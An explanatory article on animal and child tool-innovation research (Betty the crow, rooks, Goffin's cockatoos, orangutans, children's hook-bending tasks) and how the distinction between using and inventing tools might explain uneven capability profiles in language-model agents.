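# What animal and child tool-innovation studies reveal about uneven AI capability profiles

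## What is the difference between using a tool and inventing one?

Tool innovation means working out a suitable tool, and making or finding it, without having seen the solution. Psychologists who study animals and children treat it as a separate skill from tool use, because many animals and most young children are good at using tools they would not have come up with themselves. In *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) apply this distinction to language models, the text-generating programs behind modern chatbots. They point out that existing tests give a model either the tool or the instructions for making it, so they don't show whether the model would have thought of the tool unprompted. A weakness at invention is one possible reason why the same AI system can do something very hard and then fail at something that looks easier.

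### Use, manufacture and innovation

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2011 definition of animal tool use by Shumaker and colleagues. Under this definition, an animal uses a tool when it uses an object outside its own body, either loose or at least movable, to change the form, position or condition of another object more efficiently. Lifting a bucket with a hook therefore counts as tool use, but lifting it by hand does not.

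In a well-known experiment, a small bucket with a sticker inside sits at the bottom of a tall transparent tube, too deep for a child's fingers. Choosing a hooked wire over a straight one and pulling up the bucket with it is tool use. If the child has only a straight pipe cleaner, watches an adult bend another one into a hook, and then does the same, Beck, Cutting and colleagues (2014), in *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?*, call this tool manufacture. They reserve "tool innovation" for making the hook without a demonstration. The innovation gap is the difference between the success rates with and without a demonstration. It is large in young children. According to Remigereau, Roy and colleagues (2016), in *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge*, children can copy a hook from about age three and choose a ready-made one from about four,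 but only half of eight-year-olds invent one.

Some cases are borderline. In one study, Beck and colleagues first showed children a finished hook without showing them how to bend it. A child who succeeds at that point has worked out the bending alone but got the idea of making a hook from the adult. This counts as manufacture but not innovation, which requires coming up with the idea as well as making the tool.

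Animal researchers use "manufacture" more loosely, for any tool-making, and distinguish innovative tool-making within it. In *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, Laumer, Call and colleagues (2018) count tool-making as innovative if the animal makes an old tool from a new material, adapts an old tool to a new purpose, or comes up with a new type of tool. They contrast this with stereotyped tool-making, which is part of the animal's habitual repertoire. Under either definition, the tool only has to be new to the individual. A five-year-old who bends a pipe cleaner into a hook unaided has therefore innovated, even though humans have made fish hooks for at least 16,000 years.

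### What a dissociation can show

Psychologists say that two abilities dissociate when one is present and the other absent, as in children who copy hooks but do not invent them. Copying and inventing may depend on separate mental mechanisms, but this dissociation is weaker evidence for that than it seems.

Inventing a hook could simply be harder than copying one, since the inventor needs everything the copier needs and also has to come up with the idea. A difference in difficulty wouldn't by itself show that the two tasks rely on separate systems. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, repeats an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice in which a patient with brain damage can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so a damaged reading system fails on them first, and nobody would infer from this that the brain has a separate system for each kind of word.

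A dissociation in the opposite direction can count against a theory that fits the first one, as happened in memory research. In the 1960s the dominant theory held that information reaches long-term memory by passing through short-term memory. After brain surgery, the patient HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This was consistent with the theory, because long-term memory might need everything short-term memory needs and something more, which the surgery had removed. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury, yet learned new material normally. Shallice's first reaction was that this was "theoretically impossible". It was impossible under the single-route theory, and opinion moved towards a second route into long-term memory. Together, HM and KF form a double dissociation, in which each patient does well where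 the other fails.

Two patients can show opposite patterns of performance even when a single mental system supports both tasks. Suppose that performance on the first task survives mild damage to the system and then collapses, while performance on the second declines steadily. A patient with mild damage might score 95 on the first task and 70 on the second, and a patient with severe damage 10 and 30. Each patient is better at a different task, which looks like a double dissociation, but the patients differ only in how much damage the system has. Stronger evidence for separate systems would be a crossover between the patients, in which each outscores the other on one task. Different amounts of damage to one system cannot produce a crossover, provided that more damage never improves a score. A crossover is still not proof, because two components that both tasks share could produce one if each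 task depends more on a different component. In Davies's view, a double dissociation supports separate systems in the way evidence usually supports a theory, by making one explanation better than its rivals.

The counterpart of KF would be an individual who invents tools but is bad at using them. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues offer birds as the reverse case, since some species that use no tools in the wild have invented them in captivity. But a rook that bends a wire into a hook then uses it to lift the bucket, so it can both invent and use tools even though it doesn't habitually do so in the wild.

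### Evidence from brain damage

Some people with brain damage misuse everyday objects although they can still move their hands, a condition neurologists call apraxia of tool use. *The cognitive and neural bases of human tool use* (Osiurak and Massen, 2014) describes patients who light a candle correctly and then try to smoke it. To find out what such patients have lost, researchers compare their performance on two kinds of test. The first tests whether they know what familiar objects are for and how to use them. The second, called mechanical problem solving, gives them unfamiliar implements and a task such as getting a target out of a box or lifting a cylinder. Remembering what familiar tools are for does not help with the second kind, so patients have to reason from the implements' shape and material.

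In *What and How*, Hodges, Spatt and Patterson (1999) found that knowledge of familiar objects and skill with novel tools can each be impaired while the other is largely preserved. Two of their patients had semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of what words and things mean. They could no longer identify objects properly and often guessed their uses wrongly, yet they handled novel tools flawlessly. A third patient had corticobasal degeneration, which damages the parietal lobes and impairs movement. This patient chose novel tools poorly and had trouble using real ones, but had an almost normal knowledge of what the real ones were for.

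The first half of this result has held up well. Nine semantic dementia patients in *The role of conceptual knowledge in object use* performed normally with novel tools and badly with everyday ones, and sixteen in *Tool use disorders in neurodegenerative diseases* also solved mechanical problems in the normal range. The evidence for the second half is weaker. Seven patients with corticobasal disease in the same study showed the opposite pattern, but the researchers could not tell how much of it came from impaired reasoning and how much from impaired movement. A later quantitative review, *Physical understanding in neurodegenerative diseases* (2022), favors the movement explanation. If that is right, the dissociation holds in only one direction.

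Strokes and other damage to the left side of the brain show a different pattern, in which trouble with familiar tools and trouble with novel ones tend to occur together. Goldenberg and Spatt (2009), in *The neural basis of tool use*, tested 38 such patients and mapped their injuries. Damage to the parietal lobe hurt performance with both novel and common tools but left knowledge of what tools are for intact. Baumard, Osiurak and colleagues (2014), in *Tool use disorders after left brain damage*, reviewed 36 papers and found the same association. On average, patients scored 13 percentage points below healthy people with familiar tools and 18 points below on mechanical problems, and those who failed the mechanical problems also had trouble with familiar tools. The review includes no left-brain-damaged patient with the semantic dementia pattern. Osiurak proposes that all tool use, routine or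 not, draws on "technical reasoning", an understanding of how the properties of objects relate to one another. Remigereau and colleagues found some support for this in 85 healthy children aged 6 to 14, whose skill with familiar tools was more closely related to their mechanical problem solving than to their knowledge of what tools are for.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues cite Goldenberg and Spatt to argue that tool use and tool invention are distinct. But the study supports a narrower claim, that knowing a tool's purpose is distinct from being able to use it, and it groups the use of novel tools with the use of familiar ones. Goldenberg and Spatt also didn't ask anyone to invent a tool. Their novel-tool test covers selecting and using one, which is at most one part of innovation. The patients' results do show that a person can lose stored knowledge about tools and still be able to reason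 about new ones. Language models raise the opposite concern, because they have absorbed an enormous amount of writing about tools, but it is unclear what they can do when that writing doesn't help.

### Two meanings of "tool" in AI research

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. On its own, it only produces text. To let it look up today's weather or send an email, engineers connect it to other software, and most AI researchers call this software a tool. Wang and colleagues define a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model. The model uses it by writing the function's name and inputs. If asked about the weather, for instance, the model may write "It is" and then a call to a function named check_weather. A server runs the function and returns "sunny", which replaces the call, and the model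 continues writing. The model usually has a description of the tool. In *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), every tool has a name, documentation of what it does, an optional list of inputs and executable code.

A language-model agent is a model that takes many such steps toward a goal, calling functions or giving commands and reading the results before it continues. Wang and colleagues would arguably not call a model an agent if its only tool were a calculator, because a calculator neither senses the model's surroundings nor changes them.

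"Tool" also has its ordinary meaning of a physical object, which the researcher describes in words or shows in a picture. A model might read about a tube, a bucket, a piece of string and a pipe cleaner and have to say how to get the bucket out. The model only gives a plan, so the task doesn't test dexterity. (Robots can let a model handle objects, and *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2023) includes them in its classification of tools for AI.) Success with one kind of tool is poor evidence of success with the other, because calling a well-documented function is very different from realizing that a pipe cleaner can be bent into a hook.

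The hook example carries over to software, though. An agent uses a tool when it calls a calculator function supplied by its developers. It manufactures one when it writes a calculator function after reading instructions for it. It innovates when it is working through long divisions step by step, detects that this is slow, and writes the function without any outside suggestion.

One condition in the definition, that nobody has shown the solver the solution, is much harder to check in a model than in a child. Published descriptions of the bucket and hook tasks are easy to find online and may well have been in a model's training data, so its answer could be recall. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues dealt with this by building artificial puzzles and giving the objects arbitrary single-letter names.

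### Capability profiles and propensity

A capability profile is a system's levels of performance across different abilities. Two systems with the same average score can have very different profiles. Jaggedness is unevenness in a profile, especially failure on tasks that look close to ones the system does well. The International AI Safety Report used the word in February 2026. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions gold-medal mathematics alongside failures at some seemingly simple tasks, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* gives counting objects as an example. Whether two tasks look close is a human judgement. Using a function and writing one that the job needs may look similar to a programmer but depend on different abilities in a model.

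A failure to invent can also reflect a lack of capability, meaning the system cannot do it, or a low propensity, meaning it rarely does it when free to choose. A child who keeps poking at the bucket with a straight pipe cleaner may be unable to think of a hook, or may just prefer poking. Beck and colleagues report that telling children to make something did not help, which suggests that they lacked the idea and were not just reluctant. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues instead made building a tool optional for AI agents and left open a slow route to the goal without it, so that their results would reflect what a model tends to do. A low rate of building in such a test does not show that the model is incapable of it. Ordering the model to build a tool would not cleanly measure its capability for invention either, because the order reveals part of the answer, that a tool is worth building.

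A system might be an expert at using tools but poor at inventing them. Lower scores on invention than on use would not be enough to show this, since invention may just be the harder task. It would be much stronger evidence that the skills are separate if one model were better than another at using tools but worse at inventing them.

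## Which animals invent tools, and how can anyone tell?

To call a tool an invention, a researcher has to know that the solution was new to the animal. That is hard to establish for an animal that grew up in the wild. The best-known case of animal tool invention came into question for this reason fourteen years after it was published.

### Betty's hooks

In 2002 a New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight piece of garden wire into a hook. She shared an aviary in Oxford with a male, Abel. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, by Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, describes an experiment to test whether the two crows would choose a hooked wire over a straight one to lift a small bucket of meat out of a vertical tube. On the fifth trial Abel took the hooked wire away. Betty poked at the bucket with the straight one, wedged its tip into some sticky tape, pulled the other end sideways until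 the wire bent, and lifted out the bucket.

The researchers then ran 17 trials, leaving only a straight wire on top of the tube. They counted a trial as valid if either bird got the food, and as invalid if a bird dropped the wire into the tube, out of reach. Ten trials were valid, and a wire that Betty had bent brought up the food in nine of them. Excluding the trials with dropped wires slightly overstates her success, because dropping the wire is also a failure. *Cognitive psychology of tool use in New Caledonian crows (Corvus moneduloides)*, Weir's doctoral thesis (2005), describes all 17 trials. Betty had undisturbed use of the wire in 14 and bent it in ten. She got the food herself in eight of those ten. In one of the other two she dropped the bent wire, and in the other Abel pushed her aside and used it.

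Weir and colleagues concluded that Betty had made a new tool for a specific task. She had nobody to copy. As far as they knew, her only experience with bendable material since her capture was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. Her technique also differed from the ways biologists had described wild crows making hooks. Her bending seemed purposeful, since on average she started 35 seconds into a trial and was using the hook six seconds after finishing it.

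But Betty had already used ready-made wire hooks in the same tube. If a child bent the wire after that, it would count as manufacture, not innovation. Betty's hooks still count as innovation under the looser test used for animals, because the material was new.

Some details also count against the idea that she understood what she needed. In nine of the ten trials, she tried the straight wire before bending it. On one occasion, she bent it by less than 10 degrees, poked at the bucket for 62 seconds and then dropped the wire. Weir concluded that she had a partial understanding of hooks.

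### What wild crows do with sticks

Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, argued that Betty may have been doing something her species does anyway. They drew on an experiment in which 18 wild-caught crows, kept briefly in field aviaries, made 85 hooked tools from plant stems to get food out of holes in logs. As biologists expected, the crows detached forked stems and shaped a hook at the fork with their bills, but ten of the 18 also bent the shaft.

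Klump, Sugasawa and colleagues (2015) report in *Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows* that all ten crows that bent sticks did so by trapping the stick underfoot and bending it with the bill, 45 times in total. One bird also pressed its sticks against a hard surface, eight times, and another pushed one end into a hole and pulled the shaft sideways, three times. Betty also wedged one end and pulled the other, but she used tape instead of a hole.

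When wild crows bend their tools, they add a gentle curve to the shaft rather than make the hook. The curve may help the bird keep the tip in view. Because the stems are springy, a crow has to bend them well past their final shape. The same force leaves a sharp bend in garden wire, which makes a hook if it is near the end. Betty was a juvenile when researchers caught her, so she may have brought the routine from the wild.

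Rutz and colleagues offer this as an alternative explanation and accept that Betty may still have understood the task. It is also uncertain whether she had the habit. In the aviaries, some crows bent every tool they made, while eight of the 18 bent none. In other experiments Betty used sticks, bamboo skewers and thin dowels without any reported attempt to bend them, although these were stiff. A bird with the habit would still have to apply it to the wire when it needed a hook. For this reason, Colbourne and Auersperg (2025) count Betty as innovative in their review of animal tool use, *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*. She would have been applying an old routine to a new material, to make a hook instead of a curved handle.

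Rutz and colleagues suggest a control task in which Betty would not have needed to bend the wire, such as pushing food out of a horizontal tube. If she had bent it just as often there, the hooks in the bucket task would look like the result of a habit that happened to work. If she had left it straight, habit alone would not explain why she bent it to reach the bucket.

The original choice test comes close to such a control, because it supplied a hook and so made bending unnecessary. According to Weir, Betty bent the straight wire in three of its 21 trials. In two of them the hooked wire was out of her reach, and in the third it was still lying on top of the tube. This weakly suggests that she bent wire when she needed to, but three cases are very few. Even a clear result would not have shown how she came to bend wire, since a crow that had learned by trial and error to bend wire only for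 buckets would also pass the control.

Later tests of New Caledonian crows added little support for the original interpretation. Weir gave Betty thin strips of aluminium, which her usual method turned into a twisted loop. He reasoned that a bird that understood the need for a hook would soon change its technique, whereas one following a learned procedure might need tens or hundreds of trials. Weir judged that Betty found new techniques quickly, and she also straightened strips that were bent into a U. But she developed these techniques over multiple trials, and Weir could not tell whether she fully understood the task.

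Eight other captive crows took bending tests for a 2012 master's thesis. Some never bent their tools, and the rest used the same three techniques as wild crows. Rutz and colleagues found no convincing evidence of insight. Trial-and-error learning, built on actions the birds already had, explains the results at least as well as invention does.

Weir and colleagues could not have foreseen the problem, because by 2002 biologists had seen wild crows making hooked stick tools only four times, and only briefly. Nobody can list everything a species does before testing it, or everything a language model was trained on.

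### Rooks, cockatoos and orangutans

One response is to test species that are unlikely to have the habit in question. Rutz and colleagues consider rooks a more compelling case than Betty. Nobody has seen rooks forage with tools in the wild, although they live close to people and ornithologists have studied them extensively. In 2009, Bird and Emery gave four captive rooks a straight wire after the birds had practiced with ready-made hooks. According to Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues (2017) in *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, three succeeded from the first trial and the other from the fourth. The rooks put one end of the wire inside the tube, then bent the wire over the rim.

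All four rooks succeeded, which is impressive, but they had already used finished hooks, as Betty had, and only had to work out how to make one. Rooks also build nests from freshly broken twigs, so they may already have a habit of yanking and twisting.

Laumer and colleagues therefore turned to Goffin's cockatoo, an Indonesian parrot that nests in existing tree holes and has no known habit of bending twigs. They gave 13 captive-reared birds a straight pipe cleaner, a useless piece of string, and a nut in a small basket at the bottom of a tube. The birds had made straight stick tools before but had never used a hook. They had also watched an experimenter wind the pipe cleaner and the string around a pen, to let them see that only the pipe cleaner kept its shape.

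None of the cockatoos got the nut on the first trial, which lasted up to 15 minutes. Three eventually made working hooks. Fini and Figaro were in a group that received ready-made hooks along the way. Moneypenny was in a control group that did not, which makes her the clearest inventor among the birds. She first succeeded in her ninth session and became reliable in her sixteenth.

Experience with hooks was not enough for most of the others. When the researchers placed a hook in the tube, already caught on the basket's handle, most of the birds lifted the basket at once, but they still failed when they had to bend the wire themselves.

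The evidence from cockatoos now has a problem similar to Betty's, because Goffin's cockatoos no longer count as a species that never uses tools in the wild. In 2017, Laumer and colleagues could cite several months of fieldwork in the species' native range, with more than 1,800 recordings of individual birds, that had found no tool use. Colbourne and Auersperg report that researchers have since found some wild Goffin's cockatoos there making and using complex sets of tools. Colbourne and Auersperg doubt that the behavior is inherited, because only some individuals do it, their techniques vary, and their beaks are poorly suited to it.

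Orangutans do use tools in the wild, but they don't habitually use hooks. Laumer and colleagues gave five adults at Leipzig Zoo nearly the same task as the cockatoos, and two females made a hook and got the food on the first trial. Pini bit a steep bend into the wire three seconds after picking it up and had the basket after 1 minute and 44 seconds. Padana tried the straight wire first and took 5 minutes and 15 seconds. Padana's is the strongest single case of invention in these experiments because she had used a rake but never a hook, whereas Pini had used a rigid metal hook in an earlier study. Of the other three adults, one made a working hook in two of eight attempts after using a ready-made one, and two never made one.

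The cockatoos and orangutans also faced the reverse problem, in which they had to straighten a bent wire to push food out of a horizontal tube. This task partly provides the control that Betty's tests lacked, because an animal that bends wire out of habit would do the wrong thing. Four of the five orangutans solved it on the first trial, and four of the 13 cockatoos solved it eventually. The orangutans Pini and Padana and the cockatoo Fini became reliable at both tasks. Straightening is weaker evidence than bending, though, because a bent wire can straighten when an animal forces it into the tube, which is mostly how Fini did it.

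A follow-up test gave better evidence that the orangutans were shaping the tool to suit the task. The researchers fastened the basket to the bottom of the tube with Velcro, so that a shallow hook would slip off the handle. The average angle of Padana's hooks tightened from 111 degrees to 86, and that of Pini's from 137 to 69. Padana made the change early, while Pini took about eight trials.

The objection about prior habits also applies to orangutans. Colbourne and Auersperg note that great apes build nests every night, sometimes by bending and weaving branches. An orangutan that bends a wire may therefore be extending something its species already does, as a rook may be.

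These results are weak grounds for ranking the species. Two of five orangutans and none of 13 cockatoos succeeded on the first trial, but if the two species were equally likely to succeed, two successes among these 18 animals would both fall among the orangutans about one time in fifteen. The animals' bodies and histories also differed, since orangutans have hands and the rooks had practiced with hooks. One success can show that a member of a species is capable of making a hook, but not how common the ability is.

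### Insight or trial and error?

Researchers have argued over whether animals have insight since Wolfgang Köhler studied problem-solving in apes in the early twentieth century. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* repeats Thorpe's widely used definition of insight as the sudden appearance of a new and useful response that the animal did not reach by trial and error. More recent definitions require a mental model of the problem or knowledge of cause and effect. *The irreconcilability of insight* lists many others, including one from a 2016 study of capuchin monkeys that defines insight as spontaneously combining behaviors the animal has already learned. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same performance shows insight or ordinary learning.

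A sudden solution is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Weir describes an experiment by Epstein in which pigeons spontaneously pushed a box under an out-of-reach reward and climbed onto the box. The pigeons had already been through hundreds of training trials on the separate parts of the sequence. Rooks may do something similar. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* quotes rook researchers who allowed that their birds could have chained together previously rewarded actions or generalized from one task to another. The researchers also gave a reason to doubt this explanation, which was that the birds had to drop several stones to reach a worm and did not check for the reward after each one.

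Mistakes do not rule out understanding. Betty and Abel each lifted the bucket once with a straight wire, so trying the straight wire first was reasonable. It took Betty only a few seconds, and people who understand a task also make careless errors. Over the trials she tended to spend less time poking with the straight wire, which suggests some learning, but the time she spent bending it did not change.

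The cockatoos are the hardest to classify. Laumer and colleagues doubt that the birds could have learned to make hooks in the time available through random fiddling followed by reward. A bird had to bend only the far end of the wire, give it a suitable angle, turn it around, insert it, catch the handle and keep pulling until the basket cleared the rim, and only the last step brought food. However, one cockatoo, Moneypenny, had bent the wire into hook-like shapes in seven of the eight sessions before her first success. The researchers concede that she may have started bending out of frustration. In that case, she had to discover that one of the shapes she was already making could lift a basket.

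An animal that makes a hook through unaided trial and error has invented it as much as one that sees the answer at once. The claim of invention is much weaker if the animal already had the solution, from inheritance or earlier experience. The dispute over insight matters more for predicting what the animal will do next. An animal that understands why a hook works is more likely to cope when the task changes, as Padana did when the basket was stuck down, than one that has only learned that a certain action brings food.

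### Do the animals show a two-way dissociation?

Some animals seem to use tools without inventing them. Wild chimpanzees use many kinds of tool, but in an experiment by Povinelli that Weir describes, seven captive chimpanzees failed to dislodge an apple by straightening a bent pipe and pushing it through a hole. All seven had bent the same kind of piping in play, and all could dislodge the apple with a straight piece. Over four sessions, only two changed the shape of the bent pipe, once each. One chimpanzee later succeeded, after demonstrations and explicit training in bending. New Caledonian crows have similar limits. According to Colbourne and Auersperg, captive adults skilled with sticks do not make the stepped leaf tools found in some wild populations, even when they have the right leaves.

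Rooks and chimpanzees may not form a double dissociation, even though they look like opposite cases. The chimpanzees failed at only one task, and critics have pointed to their youth and impoverished rearing. The orangutans did well on a similar task, and the rooks could use their hooks as well as make them.

How often a species uses tools in the wild is also a poor guide to what it can do. Wild bonobos rarely use tools to get food, yet in captivity their tool use is as varied and complex as chimpanzees'. Wild gorillas hardly use tools at all, but nearly all the gorillas in a survey of a dozen zoos did. Habitual tool use reflects how inclined animals are to use tools in the wild, where they may have little need for them or little time to experiment. The contrast between rooks and chimpanzees is therefore weak evidence that inventing tools and using them depend on separate abilities.

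Comparing individuals on both skills is a better test. Many of the cockatoos, and the male orangutan Bimbo, could lift the basket with a hook already in place but never made one. These cases show only that an animal can use a hook without making one, not the reverse. The evidence would be stronger if one animal were better at making hooks and another were better at using them.

Betty may show such a pattern. In the choice test she picked up the hooked wire first in 7 of 13 trials, no better than chance, although she could make a hook herself. But she often put the straight wire down without using it, and in 11 of 15 trials the first wire she put in the tube was the hooked one.

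The cockatoos Figaro and Fini show a crossover in ability, with Figaro better at using hooks and Fini better at making them. Figaro used a ready-made hook from the first session in which he had one, and inserted it the right way round in 84% of trials. Fini ignored ready-made hooks until the researchers had shown her one in place, and then got the orientation right in only 56% of trials. But she became a reliable hook-maker, while Figaro made a working hook in only 6 of 21 trials.

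Results from two birds are weak evidence that the two skills are separate. Inserting a hook the right way round is only part of using it, and Fini immediately turned around hooks she had inserted the wrong way. With hooks she had bent herself, she used the correct end first in 93% of her successful trials. Her poor start with ready-made hooks may therefore have been due to inexperience or lack of interest, and none of these experiments tested enough animals on both skills to rule that out.

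## Why do children who can use a hook fail to make one?

Psychologists can test many more children than cockatoos or orangutans, and can also give children instructions, hints and tests of other abilities. After Betty bent her wire, a group led from Birmingham asked at what age children could do the same. *Making tools isn't child's play* (Beck, Apperly and colleagues, 2011) found that children aged three to five consistently failed to make a hook, even though four-year-olds knew to choose one.

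### The hook task

In Beck and colleagues' 2014 version of the task, the tube holding the bucket and its sticker was 22 cm tall with a 4 cm opening, and it stood on a wide board so that children couldn't tip it over. The experimenter put out a straight pipe cleaner and a piece of string, both 29 cm long, and told the child they could keep the sticker if they got it out. The string was only a distraction. The child had one minute and received only neutral encouragement.

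In the original procedure, a child who failed to make a hook watched the experimenter bend an identical pipe cleaner into one, then tried again. The experimenter did not put the hook in the tube, so the child still had to work out how to use it. Almost all the children who had failed, even three-year-olds, then made a hook and lifted out the bucket. In their 2011 study, Beck and colleagues report that 7% of four- to five-year-olds and 36% of five- to six-year-olds succeeded without the demonstration.

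Cutting, Apperly and Beck (2011), in *Why do children lack the flexibility to innovate tools?*, added an unbending task, in which the child has to straighten a folded pipe cleaner and use it to push a ball out of a horizontal tube. Colbourne, Auersperg and Beck (2024), in *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task*, pooled earlier experiments on both tasks and estimated that half of children solve the unbending task at about age 7 and the hook task at about 9.5.

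Individual samples vary widely around these estimates. *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking* (Beck, Williams and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of two groups. *Can object exploration or explanation-generation facilitate innovative problem-solving* (Neilson, Cutting and Tecwyn, 2026) and *It's not who you know* (Rawlings, Flynn and Kendal, 2026) each add another set of results.

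| Sample | Ages | Children | Time allowed | Success unaided | Total after demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues, 2014, younger group | 4–5 | 28 | 1 minute | 0% | 68% |
| Beck and colleagues, 2014, older group | 5–6 | 25 | 1 minute | 16% | 76% |
| Beck and colleagues, 2016, first group | 5–7 | 40 | 1 minute | 48% | all made a hook |
| Beck and colleagues, 2016, second group | 6–8 | 43 | 1 minute | 47% | 100% |
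| Neilson and colleagues | 5–7 | 83 | 5 minutes | 48% | no demonstration |
| Rawlings and colleagues | 7–11 | 256 | 3 minutes | 55% with a hook, 82% by any method | no demonstration |

Success does not rise smoothly with age across these samples, and differences in the children's backgrounds may be one reason. The 2014 sample came from a school in a mainly working-class area, whereas most parents in the study by Neilson and colleagues had higher education or a vocational equivalent.

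The success rate also depends on whether only hooks count. Of the 210 children who got the bucket out in the study by Rawlings and colleagues, 60 dragged it out with the pipe cleaner still straight. Older children were more likely to make a hook and less likely to drag. If only hooks count, 55% of the sample succeeded at an average age of 9.3, which is close to the pooled estimate. But the children who dragged the bucket out didn't need a hook, and some might have made one if dragging had failed.

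The hook task cannot show a double dissociation, because only children who fail to invent a hook see the demonstration. A child who could invent a hook but was bad at copying one would pass in the first minute, so the experimenter would never test the child's copying.

### What a demonstration adds

In the 2014 study, the experimenter showed children a finished hook before showing them how to bend one, which separates the idea of a hook from the means of making it. Of the children who had failed, 32% of the younger group and 43% of the older group succeeded after seeing the finished hook. About half of the rest succeeded after also seeing the bending. Among the six- to eight-year-olds in the 2016 study, 19 of the 23 who had failed succeeded after seeing only the finished hook. This suggests that older children who fail mostly lack the idea of the shape, whereas many younger ones cannot make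 it even after seeing it.

A weaker hint can also help. Neilson and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Neldner, Mushin and Nielsen in which children aged three to five were over nine times more likely to make a hook if a hook shape was visible.

Practice with a finished tool also helps. *The effect of prior experience on children's tool innovation* describes three studies of 299 children aged four to seven, some of whom used a ready-made tool in a warm-up. Those who did were significantly more likely to make the tool themselves when they later needed it. Older children benefited from merely seeing the tool beforehand. The researchers included the warm-up partly to make comparisons with birds fairer, because Betty and the rooks had used ready-made hooks before they bent their own. Children in the standard task have had no such practice, so their failures do not show that rooks are more inventive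 than six-year-olds.

Children remember what they learn from a demonstration, but they apply it narrowly. Beck and colleagues gave the 2014 sample the same task again three months after the first session, and 71% of the younger group and 68% of the older group made a hook without help. The study had no comparison group of children new to the task, but three months of growing up could hardly explain a rise from 0% to 71%.

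In a second experiment, Beck and colleagues changed the size, shape and color of the tube and the color of the pipe cleaner. Five- and six-year-olds almost always made a hook again, and younger children did so less consistently. In a third, with 146 children aged four to seven, those who had learned to make a hook from either a pipe cleaner or joined pieces of wooden dowel did not transfer what they had learned to the other material. In the study by Cutting and colleagues, learning to make the tool for the hook task did not help children with the unbending task, or the reverse. The demonstrations taught children how to solve one problem with one material but did not make them better at inventing tools in general.

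### Do children lack knowledge, permission or time?

Not realizing that a pipe cleaner will bend and keep its shape probably doesn't fully explain why children fail. In the first group of the 2016 study, each child bent pipe cleaners around a pen with the experimenter just before the task, and over half of them still failed. Beck and colleagues add that the 2011 study found no evidence that such practice helped.

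Neilson and colleagues tested whether more time with the materials would help children. Before the task, one group spent a minute playing with the pipe cleaner and string to find out how to use them, a second spent the minute explaining how they might use them, and a third tidied up. During the task, the experimenter also kept asking the second group why things had happened, but asked the others only what had happened. The success rates were 46%, 48% and 50%, respectively. These results were nearly five times as likely if the preparation made no difference as if it did, although a study of 83 children could have missed a small benefit.

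The children's behavior during the task was more informative. Those who succeeded spent a larger share of their time shaping and adjusting the pipe cleaner, and talked more about their plans. Those who failed spent 38% of their time jiggling the pipe cleaner or string around in the tube, compared with 14% for those who succeeded. The comparison is imperfect because a trial ended as soon as a child succeeded. Some of the children who failed had made a hook, but it was unsuitable, for instance too wide for the tube. A pass-or-fail score does not distinguish them from children who never thought of making a hook.

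Children might also believe that they are not allowed to bend an adult's things. Cutting and colleagues told children to make something, but this did not help. Colbourne and colleagues list other changes that made no difference, including making it clear that the child owned the materials and having a puppet present the task. These results make it unlikely that politeness or shyness is the main obstacle.

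The usual one-minute limit probably makes some slower children fail without creating the gap between using a hook and making one. The children who succeeded in the study by Neilson and colleagues took 111 seconds on average, so some of them would have failed under that limit. Yet the study's overall success rate was about the same as that of the 2016 group of similar age, who had only a minute.

### Do they lack mental flexibility?

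A child who keeps poking at the bucket with a straight pipe cleaner may be stuck on a bad strategy. Executive function is the set of control processes that let people stop an unhelpful action, hold information in mind and switch between tasks. It improves during the same years as hook-making, so limited executive function is a natural explanation for the failure.

In one test, Beck and colleagues asked their second group of 43 children to press a button on the left for a cat and on the right for a monkey, even when the picture appeared on the opposite side. In another, the children had to count the dots on a series of screens and remember the totals, and in a third they had to switch between two rules. None of these scores predicted who would make a hook. Only vocabulary did, which the researchers had included as a rough stand-in for general intelligence. Children who made a hook averaged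 74.5 on the vocabulary test, and those who failed averaged 64.6.

With 20 successes and 23 failures, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of executive function. But two other experiments that the paper describes also found no sign of an effect. Making children wait before they started, to discourage impulsive attempts, did not improve their performance, and neither did prompting them at regular intervals to try a different strategy.

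Another candidate is divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. The 40 children in the first group turned blank circles into as many different drawings as they could, then listed uses for a brick and a blanket. Their scores did not predict whether they made a hook either. The sample was again small, but the result is plausible because children can score on the tests with any idea, while the hook task requires one particular idea that solves the problem.

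Researchers also describe the hook task as an ill-structured problem, which is one where the solver lacks information about the starting point, the goal or how to get from one to the other. A child facing the tube knows what is on the table and wants the sticker, but does not know how to get it. Beck and colleagues tested this idea by giving children five minutes to divide between six small jobs, with rules about the order. Scores on this test did not predict hook-making.

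That is not decisive, because planning a set of chores may have little to do with inventing a tool. The label's larger weakness is that it describes the difficulty more than it explains it. Nobody tells children how to transform the pipe cleaner in the unbending task either, yet they solve it about two and a half years earlier.

### Imagining a shape that does not exist yet

Colbourne and colleagues propose that children have trouble imagining how objects could fit together in an arrangement they have not seen. A child can see that a finished hook would catch the bucket's handle, but to invent the hook from a straight wire, the child has to imagine both the new shape and how it would catch the handle.

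Infants show a similar pattern. Ten-month-olds will pull a hoop to get a toy that is touching the inside of the hoop, but not a toy in the middle of it, even though the same pull would bring that toy too. Some toddlers can use a tool to reach across a gap at around 18 months, usually after a demonstration or hint. Most don't manage it without help until around 30 months.

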